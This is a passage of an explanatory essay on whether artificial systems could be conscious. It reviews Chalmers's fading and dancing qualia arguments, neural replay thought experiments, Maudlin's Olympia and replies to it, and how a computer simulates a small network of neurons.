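The argument resembles the old paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain would have to be a heap. Chalmers replies that his argument does not assume that one neuron can never make a difference. He considers the possibility that consciousness declines gradually and rejects it because of what it implies about Joe.

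Searle had described the middle of the series differently. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. This patient is not mistaken about his experience, so step 5 would be false. Chalmers asks what in the patient's head could be having this desperate thought. The remaining neurons are firing just as they would if he were calmly enjoying the game, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips. Unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, the patient cannot be having this thought.

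### Dancing qualia

Chalmers gives a second argument because, even if Robot is conscious, its experiences might differ from the original person's. It might see blue where the person sees red. The systems in between might see various purples, and they need not be badly wrong about anything, because they would still experience a difference wherever they reported one.

Chalmers compares the original brain with versions in which chips have replaced 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the neurons. If the original sees red and the all-chip version sees blue, the ten steps between them cannot all be too small to notice. So two of these brains must differ in only a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For illustration, Chalmers supposes that one is all neurons and sees red, and the other is one tenth silicon and sees blue.

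Chalmers then imagines installing a copy of the silicon tenth in the first person's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch makes the apple on the table look blue instead of red, and flipping it back makes it look red again. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person doesn't flinch, hesitate or mention anything odd. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that an attentive person's experience of colour could change back and forth without the person ever noticing. The same argument applies to the claim that the silicon copy has no experience at all, in which case flipping the switch would make the red vivid or faint.

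Chalmers acknowledges that the argument does not rule out differences in experience that are too slight to notice, or differences at the edge of the visual field when the person isn't attending to it. He also limits the replacement to a small part of the brain, because replacing half of it at once might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

Chalmers sees no point in doing the experiment, because everyone knows that the person would report no change. But as with the dynamic clamp, the report would not be evidence of whether the person's consciousness had changed. The argument depends entirely on how implausible it is that someone's consciousness could change without their noticing.

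Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain are always being replaced. If a change of material could alter experience without anyone noticing, people's experiences of colour might be switching all the time, which makes the idea seem even less plausible. A biological naturalist can answer that when one sodium ion replaces another in a living cell, sodium still crosses the membrane, whereas in the chip it does not. This difference is a principled reason to treat the two cases differently if the flow of sodium matters to experience, but the biological naturalist still needs a reason to think that it does.

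### Who should trust Joe?

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) notes that the argument is meant for people who suspect that silicon cannot support experience. These people don't trust Robot when it says that it sees vivid red. If they did, they wouldn't need the argument. Some systems in the series differ from Robot by only a few neurons, and it would be odd to trust those while distrusting Robot. One could extend trust from the original person towards Robot, or distrust from Robot towards the person, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours extending trust.

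Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be wrong. Suppose that one part of the brain checks on experience by sending queries to the other parts, and that chips have replaced the visual areas. Even if the chips produce no experience of red, they will send back the signal that the visual areas would have sent, because the surgeon chose them to do so. The check will therefore indicate that Joe is seeing vivid red. He compares this to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches someone's eyes, so that even a person with good eyesight will call the tree green.

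Chalmers's best reply is that Joe's false reports would be more surprising than Robot's. If Robot has no experience, there is nobody there to be mistaken. Joe is conscious, and conscious people who are rational and paying attention can usually judge their experiences fairly well. That seems true of the people we know, but none of them has chips that send the brain's usual signals without the usual experience, so we can infer little from them about someone who does.

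Chalmers faces a similar problem with patients who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. He sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe is impaired too, because the process by which he judges his own experience fails completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his functional organisation matches that of a healthy person, but Block answers that this assumes only organisation matters. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks Block has found a real weakness, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired it, because Joe's situation is so bizarre.

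Schwitzgebel is open to the conclusion. He thinks it unlikely that, of all the intelligent species that probably exist in the universe, humans happen to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness. He also grants that it would be simpler if Joe, Robot and the original person were all conscious and right about their experiences. But people who doubt that silicon can support experience already suspect that nature is not so simple, and the argument gives them no new reason to accept the conclusion.

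### Changing without noticing

Harnad makes a related objection to the dancing argument. Chalmers assumes that the two circuits affect the rest of the brain identically, so flipping the switch changes nothing the person says or does. This would be true even if feeling were a physical property that only one circuit had. Harnad concludes that Chalmers has derived only what he had already assumed.

The person's silence follows from identical function, but Chalmers's conclusion needs another step. He first derives that nobody would notice the change, then claims that such a large change could not go unnoticed. This second claim does not follow from identical function. Harnad objects to it that noticing is itself something people feel. Chalmers says that if noticing were not a matter of function, it would be a "thin event", with no effect on anything the person does. Harnad holds that the difference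 between feeling and not feeling could be enormous without affecting what the person does.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, agree with Chalmers that nobody could experience colours switching back and forth without noticing, but they deny that anyone in his thought experiment experiences such switching. They call the person CarboBob when the neural circuit is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one, so the experience changes. But for someone to experience the change, SiliBob would have to compare his blue with CarboBob's red.

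Van Heuveln and colleagues think that people remember a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms they used to see it. Those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which the switch exchanges. SiliBob would therefore remember the apple as blue, just as he now sees it, and CarboBob would remember it as red, so neither would notice a change.

Chalmers could reply that this still makes SiliBob wrong. If he is the same person as CarboBob, he believes that the apple looked blue a second ago, when it looked red. Van Heuveln and colleagues decline to say whether there are one or two people in the story, because they think any answer would assume what is in dispute. But even if there is only one person, misremembering a colour is a smaller mistake than failing to notice the colour change while looking at it.

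The memory reply is less useful if the switch changes the colour from vivid to faint. SiliBob may remember only faint red, so he experiences no change. But he still insists that the red he sees now is vivid, and he is wrong about that for the same reason as Joe. The memory reply therefore doesn't answer the fading qualia argument. This may matter more now, because Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger in 1995, but Mogensen reports that he preferred the fading qualia argument by 2010.

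### Half a brain, half an experience?

Mogensen tries to avoid both horns of the fading argument's dilemma. He asks us to imagine a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else.

Suppose that seeing the basketball game is a certain overall pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. On this view, Joe is a borderline case. There is no fact about whether he is having the original vivid experience, and he is definitely not having a different one, such as a pale, muffled version of it. So no one in the series is definitely conscious but wrong about his experience, and there is no single neuron whose replacement definitely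 ends the experience.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be borderline cases of consciousness. It seems to be partly up to us whether to call a statue bronze, but not whether someone is in pain. Mogensen replies that it is also hard to believe in a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures, because life evolved gradually from single cells to humans. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity should expect borderline cases, because what counts as brain activity is vague. Assuming that consciousness has no borderline cases therefore comes close to assuming that it is not a form of brain activity.

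Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, though nobody can locate them. If they are right, vivid experience stops all at once when one particular neuron is replaced. Mogensen argues that this needn't be mysterious. He imagines someone writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. Similarly, whatever carries an experience in the brain might degrade while the experience still presents bright uniforms and a loud crowd. Joe would then be right about how the game looks and sounds to him.

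Sebastián and Martínez, whom Mogensen discusses, offer a mathematical model of a sudden loss. Let $H$ be the vividness of experience and let $L$ fall as the number of active neurons falls. Vividness changes over time according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5.$$

When $L = 0$, vividness can settle at 1. As $L$ falls to −0.25, that value declines to about 0.71. Below −0.25, vividness can settle only at 0, so a tiny further loss of neurons makes it collapse. Mogensen points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys such an equation. Vividness also passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it collapses, so the model lacks the kind of jump that Chalmers rejects.

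The order of replacement creates a problem for Mogensen's own proposal. If the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first, we would expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache. He would then definitely be conscious, and wrong about being able to see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The activity in Joe's auditory neurons would then count as hearing only if the whole pattern, including the chips, counted as brain activity. On this view, people who lose their visual cortex keep their other senses because their remaining neurons still form a complete pattern, with no visual information in it. Mogensen cites some support for this holistic view and notes that Chalmers accepts a form of it, but in the earlier *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) he called his reliance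 on it the greatest weakness of his response.

### A part that does everything a neuron does

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does, which all these objections allow. He argues that two physically different systems are only ever functionally similar to some degree. A chip may respond a millisecond late, or two signals that used to arrive together may now arrive slightly apart. These differences add up as the surgeon replaces more neurons, and they affect behaviour as well as what happens inside the head. So experience might change a little at first and then a lot. The person's reports might change with it, in which case replacement would not have to produce a healthy, rational person who is wrong about their own experience.

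Chalmers has answered that neurons are noisy. The same neuron doesn't always respond the same way in the same situation, so a chip is good enough if its response falls within the neuron's own range. Godfrey-Smith replies that this works for a single response but not over time. Neurons change with use, and their later responses depend on those changes, so small differences compound.

They surely do, but noise would also make two identical living brains diverge, and nobody would conclude that one of them had stopped being conscious. The woman with the chips might become a slightly different person without losing any experience. Godfrey-Smith's objection removes one reason for thinking that biological details can't matter, but he accepts that it doesn't show that they do.

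Cao has doubts about replacing neurons because a replacement would have to do so much. Neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue and affects other cells. They also change their own future responses, and Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output. Glia regulate synapses. A replacement would also have to work fast enough for behaviour to keep up with events, and simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Block mentions transmitters that spread slowly through the fluid outside cells, and direct openings between neurons that let many kinds of molecules through. If all these processes matter to how a brain works, perhaps only something very like a neuron could replace one.

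Not everyone thinks a replacement has to copy so much detail. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that living cells may be crucial to a brain's functions even though different arrangements of cells can perform the same function. Living things keep working while their parts change, much as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it moves on. The patterns that matter may therefore appear only at a coarser scale than the single cell. Cao doubts that this scale has patterns that very different materials could share.

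Chalmers can accept everything Cao says. His principle is that if something has the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. If no silicon part could do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has that organisation, and the principle implies nothing about whether silicon systems are conscious. Cao says that her argument is compatible with the principle. But the principle would then be of little help in working out whether a computer could be conscious.

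To see what happens if the chips must also handle chemicals, growth and electric fields, consider how a chip's task changes during the operation.

| What the neuron does | What a chip next to living cells must do | What a chip among other chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a transmitter at a synapse | Release the same chemical | Send a number |
| Gives off nitric oxide | Release the gas, and detect it from other cells | Send a number to every chip within range |
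| Grows new connections and loses old ones | Form and break contacts with living cells | Change a list of the chips it sends signals to |
| Contributes to the electric field around it | Drive currents through the surrounding fluid | Calculate how the field would have affected each chip |

Early in the operation, the chips have to be chemical and electrical devices as well as computers, or the remaining neurons will stop working normally. By the end, the chips can calculate all these effects instead, so each chip does what it would have done if the gas and the field were still there.

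Functionalists would say that nothing that matters has been lost. Godfrey-Smith disagrees because he suspects that large-scale electrical activity is part of what makes a brain conscious, and he holds that an artificial system would need something physically like it. Chalmers could avoid the disagreement by having the chips produce real gas and fields even once every neuron has been replaced. But the result would be so close to a duplicate of a brain that Godfrey-Smith could accept that it is conscious. The argument challenges his view only if the chips stop producing the gas and fields, and it then depends on the claim that Joe could not be so wrong about his experience.

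### From many chips to one computer

After the operation, the woman's head contains about as many chips as it once had neurons, all working at the same time. A brain simulation usually runs on far fewer processors, which update one modelled neuron after another. In 1995, Chalmers sketched how to reduce the many parts to one. The blog post *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022) describes how he later used gradual replacement to consider whether someone who uploaded their mind to a computer would still be conscious.

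In that version, tiny people replace the neurons, each doing the work of one cell. One person then takes over another's job and keeps a written record of both cells' states, and this continues until a single person does all the work with a huge stack of records. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, with its slips of paper. Chalmers holds that in both cases the whole system is conscious if the records keep the neurons' pattern of interaction. The same steps lead from a head full of chips to one processor with a large memory.

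This works only if every merger preserves the functional organisation, including what the system would have done in other circumstances. Speed is also a problem, because a processor that does the work of billions of chips in turn may be far too slow to control a body at a basketball game. Chalmers admits that a normal brain would not work with a very slow circuit installed in it. He suggests slowing the rest of the system down to match, and thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change what someone experiences. The game would then have to slow down too, or the computer would have to simulate it.

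People who believe that silicon neurons could support experience can still deny that the simulation does, but whether this is consistent depends on why they accepted the neurons. Suppose they were persuaded by the argument that Joe could not be so wrong about his experience. Gradually merging the many chips into one processor creates a second series of cases, and the same dilemma applies to it. If experience fades along the way, someone in the middle is as wrong as Joe would be. To deny that the simulation has experience, they therefore have to show that merging the chips changes the functional organisation at some point.

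Harnad accepts an artificial heart because of what it physically does, and he could accept an artificial neuron for the same reason if it had the physical properties that feeling requires. He can object to Chalmers's chips even before they are merged, because each chip is already a small computer that calculates what a neuron would do. This objection would not apply to an artificial neuron that moved real ions across a real membrane.

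Proponents of IIT can accept that a silicon brain could be conscious and still object to the mergers. In such a brain, two parts can act on a third at the same time, whereas after the mergers one processor reads two records in turn and then changes a third. Chalmers can reply that the pattern of dependence is the same, because the third record would have been different if either of the other two had been. But according to IIT, consciousness depends on how the transistors affect one another, so experience could disappear during the mergers even if the system kept describing it as vivid.

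## Replaying recorded neural activity

Gradual replacement keeps the interactions among a brain's neurons but changes what the neurons are made of. In a replay, the living neurons remain and fire exactly as before, but they no longer affect one another's firing. Consciousness should therefore disappear in a replay if it depends on functional organisation, but remain if it depends only on the physical activity of neurons.

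In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) develop an idea from a 1981 story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. They start from the hypothesis that spikes cause consciousness, then describe a replay in stages, asking at each stage whether the reader still believes it. A woman watches a screen and presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every spike in every neuron of her brain. Nobody can do this yet. The largest electrode array in 2022 had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

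### From replay to scattered neurons

In the first stage, electrodes make every neuron repeat its recorded activity. This requires a voltage clamp, an amplifier that compares a neuron's voltage with a target voltage and injects the current needed to make them match. Physiologists have already done this with a single nerve ending in a squid. They recorded a spike and played it back into the same ending, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had the first time.

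Suppose neuron A's spike originally made neuron B fire. In the replay, both fire at the same times as before, but the amplifier would make B fire whatever A did. The neurons that control the woman's hand fire too, so she presses the button. Anyone who thinks she does not see green has to give up the hypothesis that spikes are enough for experience. They also have to explain why the same spikes in the same cells came with an experience the first time but not the second.

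Before the second stage, the experimenters replace the receptors at the brain's synapses with versions that stop working under light. When they illuminate the brain, no neuron in it can affect another. The amplifiers still produce every recorded spike, and the connections to the spinal cord still work, so the woman presses the button again. If she saw green in the first stage but not in the second, working synapses must contribute something to her experience besides helping to cause spikes.

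In the third stage, a surgeon cuts the visual cortex free, keeps its cells alive, and moves it away from the rest of the brain. The replay continues in both pieces. If closing the synapses made no difference to the experience, it is hard to see why cutting the tissue would. If the experience survives the cut but not the move, then the distance between brain regions matters, and Gidon and colleagues ask whether the size of a brain would then affect its consciousness. If the experience also survives the move, the surgeon can keep cutting until the neurons are all separated and scattered, each still replaying its recorded activity. Few people will believe that these neurons together have the experience of seeing green.

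Gidon and colleagues argue that many theories give no reason to stop before this point. On the global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely across its regions, and a replay reproduces the whole pattern of broadcasting. They say the same about a theory of their own, which concerns how certain cells in the cortex combine their inputs. People who tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field can stop at the third stage, because moving the tissue changes the field, and proponents of IIT can stop at the first, because the amplifiers prevent the neurons from constraining one another.

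### Nothing depends on anything else

Functionalists can stop at the first stage too, and more easily than Gidon and colleagues allow. Broadcasting means that activity in one place affects activity in many others. When every neuron follows a recording, the timing is the same, but no neuron's firing depends on another's, so nothing is broadcast.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave this answer to Zuboff's story in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), long before the 2022 version. He points out that in an ordinary brain, if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired. This is no longer true once a device fires B on schedule. He adds that a neuron's place in a pattern depends on its role. If a surgeon swapped two neurons in your brain, you would have the same pattern of activity only if each now fired when the other used to. Scattered neurons that affect nothing have no roles, so on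 this view they do not have a working brain's pattern of activity.

This deals with all three stages at once, but it makes the woman's experience depend on counterfactuals. On this view, she sees green partly because her neurons would have done something else if the light had been red. Functionalists also need counterfactuals to deny that Putnam's stone runs every program. The next two cases are meant to show that consciousness cannot depend on counterfactuals in this way.

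### A clamp that injects no current

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a replay in an artificial brain of five identical neurons with sodium, potassium and leak channels. The neurons are arranged in a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex, and each excites one of the five neurons. A synapse loses half its strength after each spike and recovers over about a second, which prevents runaway activity.

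The subject's task is to respond to the colour of a light. Green turns on both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue turns on only one node, which makes one neuron fire but is too weak to make the others fire. Gidon and colleagues use the task to stand in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks produces an experience, and they invite readers to substitute their own. They do not claim that five neurons are conscious.

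They recorded the voltage of all five neurons under green light, then played it back in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of its neighbours' activity, which in effect cuts the connections. A feedback replay works like a laboratory voltage clamp. It monitors each neuron and injects current only when the voltage starts to depart from the recording. The table shows the results of the feedback replay.

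| Light | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire | Would red light now give a different result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five | Yes |
| None | On | Replaces the input from both nodes | All five | No |
| Red | On | Replaces the input from the missing node | All five | No |
| Green | On | None | All five | No |

In both the first and last rows, the light is green, the neurons excite one another normally, and the clamp supplies no current. Gidon and colleagues call these cases "Nothing type I" and "Nothing type II". But when the clamp is on, the network can no longer tell colours apart. It follows one fixed sequence whatever the input, so they call the clamp a counterfactual eraser. If consciousness depends on the computation, and the computation includes what the network would do under other lights, then switching on the clamp changes or ends the experience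 without changing anything that happens in the neurons.

Gidon and colleagues take this paradox as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation, in machines or in brains. They suggest it may depend instead on "natural counterfactuals", which come from the brain's physical make-up. Living tissue and a chip might perform the same computation at ordinary temperatures, but they would respond very differently to heat, pressure or a change in acidity. Gidon and colleagues say that nobody can erase these counterfactuals without altering the brain's structure or dynamics.

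The clamp is a problem for this suggestion too. Acid might normally change when a neuron fires, but a clamped neuron would fire on schedule anyway. One could answer that the neuron itself has not changed and would still respond to acid if someone disconnected the clamp. But it would then respond to red light as well, so a functionalist can give the same answer.

Channels in a real brain, unlike those in the simulation, open and close partly at random, so a second green light would never produce exactly the same voltages as the first. Gidon and colleagues accept that the clamp would therefore have to keep injecting corrections. A clamp on living tissue would never be completely inactive, although the corrections might be very small.

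IIT has a similar consequence, as they point out. With the clamp on, the neurons have fewer possible states and transitions, so Φ falls sharply even if the actual activity is the same. Proponents of IIT accept this, and hold that a brain could be highly conscious while all its neurons were silent, provided the neurons could still affect one another.

### Olympia

Maudlin's own case adds counterfactuals to a machine instead of removing them. He asks how little a machine could physically do and still run a program. He starts with Klara, an ordinary clockwork computer running a program that computational functionalists think is enough for a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. Maudlin then takes four steps to turn Klara into a machine that physically does much less.

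1. Work out which trough Klara uses at each step of one particular run, and whether it fills the trough, empties it or leaves it alone.
2. Put the troughs in the order in which Klara uses them. If it returns to a trough, build another one there and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value.
3. Replace Klara with a mechanical arm that travels once along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara filled, and the arm knocks out the plugs of those that Klara emptied.
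4. Beside each trough, put a copy of Klara, jammed by a block of wood in the state that Klara was in at that step. Connect the block by a chain to a float in the trough. A latch holds the float at the expected water level until the arm arrives and releases it. If the water is at a different level, the float moves and pulls out the block, so that this copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops.

Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia. Suppose, for example, that the program reverses the state of every trough, and that the builders designed the arm for a run in which the troughs start full, empty, full.

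| Troughs at the start | Result with Klara | Result with the arm alone | Result with Olympia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, empty, full | Empty, full, empty | Empty, full, empty | Empty, full, empty |
| Empty, empty, full | Full, full, empty | Empty, full, empty | Full, full, empty |
| Full, full, full | Empty, empty, empty | Empty, full, empty | Empty, empty, empty |

The arm alone gets the first case right, but it is not running the program, because its movements do not depend on what is in the troughs. Olympia is running the program, since it gets every case right. Yet in the first case no float moves and every copy of Klara stays jammed, so Olympia's physical activity is the same as the arm's.

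This sets three claims against one another:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the experience.
2. A machine that performs only a trivial computation does not have it.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so an inert object that does not interact with the system makes no difference.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone does not. But the third implies that either both have a toothache or neither does, because their activity is the same.

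Maudlin sharpens the conflict with two small changes. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the second, the chains rust until they would snap if pulled. If the first two claims are true, the toothache stops when the metal goes in, or when the rust reaches a certain depth, although nothing that moves in the machine has changed.

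Maudlin assumes that counterfactuals solve the problem of everything running every program, as Klein (2018) notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, but he argues that they create a new one. A functionalist who drops counterfactuals must accept that the bare arm has a toothache, and one who keeps them must accept that a piece of metal that touches nothing can take the toothache away. The argument doesn't depend on finding it silly that troughs and floats could feel pain. Maudlin explicitly refuses to trust such reactions, because he finds it just as mysterious that nerve impulses can produce a toothache.

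Maudlin defends the third claim by pointing out that a pain happens at a particular time, and that stimulating a brain produces experiences at the time of the stimulation. He also compares Olympia with a pinball machine. If someone removes pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although a different shot would now go elsewhere. The corresponding change in a brain would be to cut an idle synapse. If recordings of every neuron before and after the cut matched perfectly, few neuroscientists would think that the cut had made the person unconscious.

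*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by changing neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is some evidence that activity matters, but it does not show that unused capacities never matter, since an anaesthetic changes both activity and unused capacities.

### Letting the arm have the toothache

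Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, accepts that the bare arm has the experience. Hardcastle compares it to a machine of the same kind that multiplies numbers but happens to receive only pairs that include a zero. Its answer is always zero, and the parts that would handle other numbers never move. Hardcastle thinks nobody would conclude from this that machines can't multiply. A particular act of multiplying depends only on what the machine does at the time, whereas running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers.

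Hardcastle treats experience in the same way. The arm has the toothache because it produces the right outputs from the right inputs, but it is not "a conscious system", because it would not have the right experiences in other circumstances. Hardcastle accepts that if the wind blew some leaves into a pattern that briefly matched someone's brain state, the leaves would have that person's experience for that moment.

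This removes the contradiction by giving up the second claim, but it has two serious drawbacks. If leaves can have an experience because of their momentary pattern, it is hard to deny that scattered neurons firing in the recorded order can have one too. The view also no longer explains why a complex computation should matter to what a system feels now.

### Counting only the parts that work

Another reply is to restrict which counterfactuals count. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so extra structure is unnecessary. Kanai and Ma count Klein, and an earlier reply to Maudlin by the philosopher Eric Barnes, as allies. They themselves hold that a counterfactual matters only if the part that carries it is also active in producing the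 system's present state.

Their example is a machine with two bits, $x$ and $y$. The machine would behave differently if $y$ were flipped because of the part that stores $y$, and it reads and rewrites that same part at every step of the actual run. No idle parts have to be added to make the counterfactual true. In Olympia, the arm carries out the actual run, while separate parts, the jammed copies of Klara, make the counterfactuals true.

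Kanai and Ma mistakenly describe the arm as the idle part, though it is almost the only thing that moves. But their rule gives a clear result when applied to the copies. The copies are idle, so their counterfactuals do not count, and Olympia has no more of the program's organisation than the bare arm has. Neither has a toothache, and the piece of metal and the rust make no difference, which removes the contradiction.

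This reply gives up the first claim, as Maudlin states it. Olympia meets the usual definition of running a program, but that is no longer enough for consciousness. Maudlin would welcome this. He never argued that silicon brains, or even brains made of water pipes, could not be conscious, and he thinks that a system's counterfactuals have to come directly from its physical activity. The reply therefore saves a functionalism about causes, but not the view that any machine running the right program is conscious. Anyone who builds a brain simulation then has to ask how the computer produces each state, as well as whether it would produce the right ones.

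The rule is less well supported than the result it gives. Kanai and Ma say that idle parts do not meet their conditions for belonging to a system's own organisation. One of those conditions is that interventions have regular effects, and the copies of Klara seem to meet it, because changing the water level in a trough always starts the corresponding copy. Activity therefore seems to be an additional requirement, which needs its own defence.

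It also has to account for silent neurons. Suppose again that neuron B fires only if A fires and C does not. When B fires, C's silence is part of the reason. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* similarly points out that a neuron in an artificial network still carries information when it doesn't fire. But the jammed copies of Klara are in the same position as C, because the arm keeps moving only because none of them has started. If C counts because its silence makes a difference, the copies should count too.

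One could say that C counts because it fires at other times. Then the rule needs a time limit, and it isn't obvious how recently a neuron must have fired to affect a toothache that lasts half a second. Or one could accept that silent neurons contribute nothing to present experience, so removing them would change nothing until they would have fired. That is surprising but not absurd, and it agrees with Maudlin about the idle synapse, though IIT implies that silent neurons can contribute.

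The rule removes the paradox of the clamp for the five simulated neurons. Under green light, the neurons drive one another and the clamp injects nothing, so its power to intervene does not count. The neurons keep their own tendency to respond to one another, even though the clamp would prevent any change in the next neuron if one were forced to stay silent. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it.

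The two functionalist replies can imply different things about the first stage of the 2022 experiment. If experience requires that B would have stayed silent had A not fired, the woman stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins. But the 2025 simulation shows that a feedback clamp leaves the synapses working and supplies only the missing input from the eyes. If only active parts count, the clamp is more like a visual implant than a recording, and she may well still see green. Her experience would end in the second stage, when the light closes her synapses and the amplifiers have to supply all the neurons' input.

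### Are replayed neurons conscious?

The same stages can be used to test the view that consciousness depends on physical activity. The replayed neurons are alive, and when the clamp changes their voltage, their sodium channels open and sodium ions cross the membrane as they did during the recording. If such processes are enough for consciousness, the woman sees green in the first stage. Gidon and colleagues find that Searle's view does not settle when she would stop seeing it. For example, the brain's "causal powers" might lie in how spikes travel along nerve fibres, and replayed spikes travel the same way.

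Searle's comparison with digestion suggests that she would see green. If someone recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer controlled one another. A replayed stomach would digest food. Gidon and colleagues ask why a replayed brain should be different. A sceptic who thinks that experience is like pumping or digestion should expect the replay to produce it. If the sceptic denies that it would, they must accept the functionalist claim that experience depends on how the parts influence one another.

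The comparison gives less support to the claim that scattered neurons would have experience. Heart cells spread around a laboratory would pump nothing, however well timed their contractions, because they must pull on the same chamber to pump. So a view based on physical activity can consistently say that experience survives the replay and ends with the surgery. It then has to name something physical that the neurons do together. Generating an electromagnetic field is one candidate. Naming another process inside each cell, such as the movement of calcium, would not help, because the experimenters could record and replay that too.

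A biological naturalist might instead require both living cells and real interaction among them. This rules out the scattered neurons and the digital simulation, and is probably the most natural position for someone who finds it implausible that either is conscious. But it makes functional organisation necessary for consciousness, even if not sufficient. Its defenders must also explain what counts as interaction when a clamp is ready to intervene but doesn't, so the problem of idle machinery isn't limited to functionalists.

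The replay does not seem able to settle whether activity or causal interaction matters, although Gidon and colleagues call it a "plausible and decisive" way to find out. The woman presses the button in every stage because the amplifiers fire the neurons that move her hand, so the button press can't settle the question. Asking her afterwards would not settle it either, as with the dynamic clamp.

Visual implants raise the same difficulty. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see spots of light and even colours, so neurons can produce experience without their usual inputs. Gidon and colleagues point out that if interaction among neurons is essential, adding electrodes to control more of the brain must at some point reduce what the patient sees. But the patient, like Joe at the basketball game, might go on describing a clear picture. Research on pain would face the same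 uncertainty. If activity recorded during agony were replayed across an animal's whole brain, the animal would show the same signs of agony whether it was suffering or as unconscious as under a deep anaesthetic.

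## The same network on an ordinary computer and on a brain-like chip

Replaying a recording can stop a brain's neurons from influencing one another. In a computer simulation the modelled neurons do influence one another, but only through a processor that deals with them in turn. The two-bit machine that Kanai and Ma describe is small enough to show what this involves. In symbols, its rules are

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u,$$

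where $u$ is the input, a prime marks the value at the next step and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 only when two bits differ. If $x$ and $y$ start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the machine goes through these states:

| Step | $x$ (output) | $y$ | Input $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | |

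### One processor for every unit

An engineer could build this network from two flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. One wire carries $y$ to the flip-flop for $x$. Another carries $x$ to an exclusive-or gate, which combines it with $u$ and sends the result to the flip-flop for $y$. When a clock ticks, both flip-flops update at the same moment.

In a stored-program computer, $x$ and $y$ are bits at two memory addresses, and no wire runs from one to the other. For each step of the network, the processor fetches and carries out instructions like these:

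1. Copy $x$ from memory into register A.
2. Copy $y$ from memory into register B.
3. Combine A with $u$ and keep the result in A.
4. Write B to the address of $x$.
5. Write A to the address of $y$.

The copies are necessary because the processor does one thing at a time, while $x$ and $y$ are supposed to change together. If the program overwrote $x$ first and then used the new value to compute $y$, $y$ would be 1 at step 2 instead of 0.

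To simulate a million such pairs of bits, the processor can repeat the five instructions a million times with different addresses. One exclusive-or circuit then computes the outputs of all million simulated gates. While the processor works on one pair, the others stay unchanged in memory.

If someone stops the program between steps, flips $y$ and restarts it, the later outputs change just as they would in the wired network. But a flip right after instruction 2 has no effect, because the processor has already copied the old value and is about to overwrite the flipped one. In the wired network, a flip can affect $x$ at any point up to the tick, because the flip-flop for $y$ feeds the one for $x$ until then. So the program matches the network from one whole step to the next, but not within a step.

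### The unfolded circuit and the lookup table

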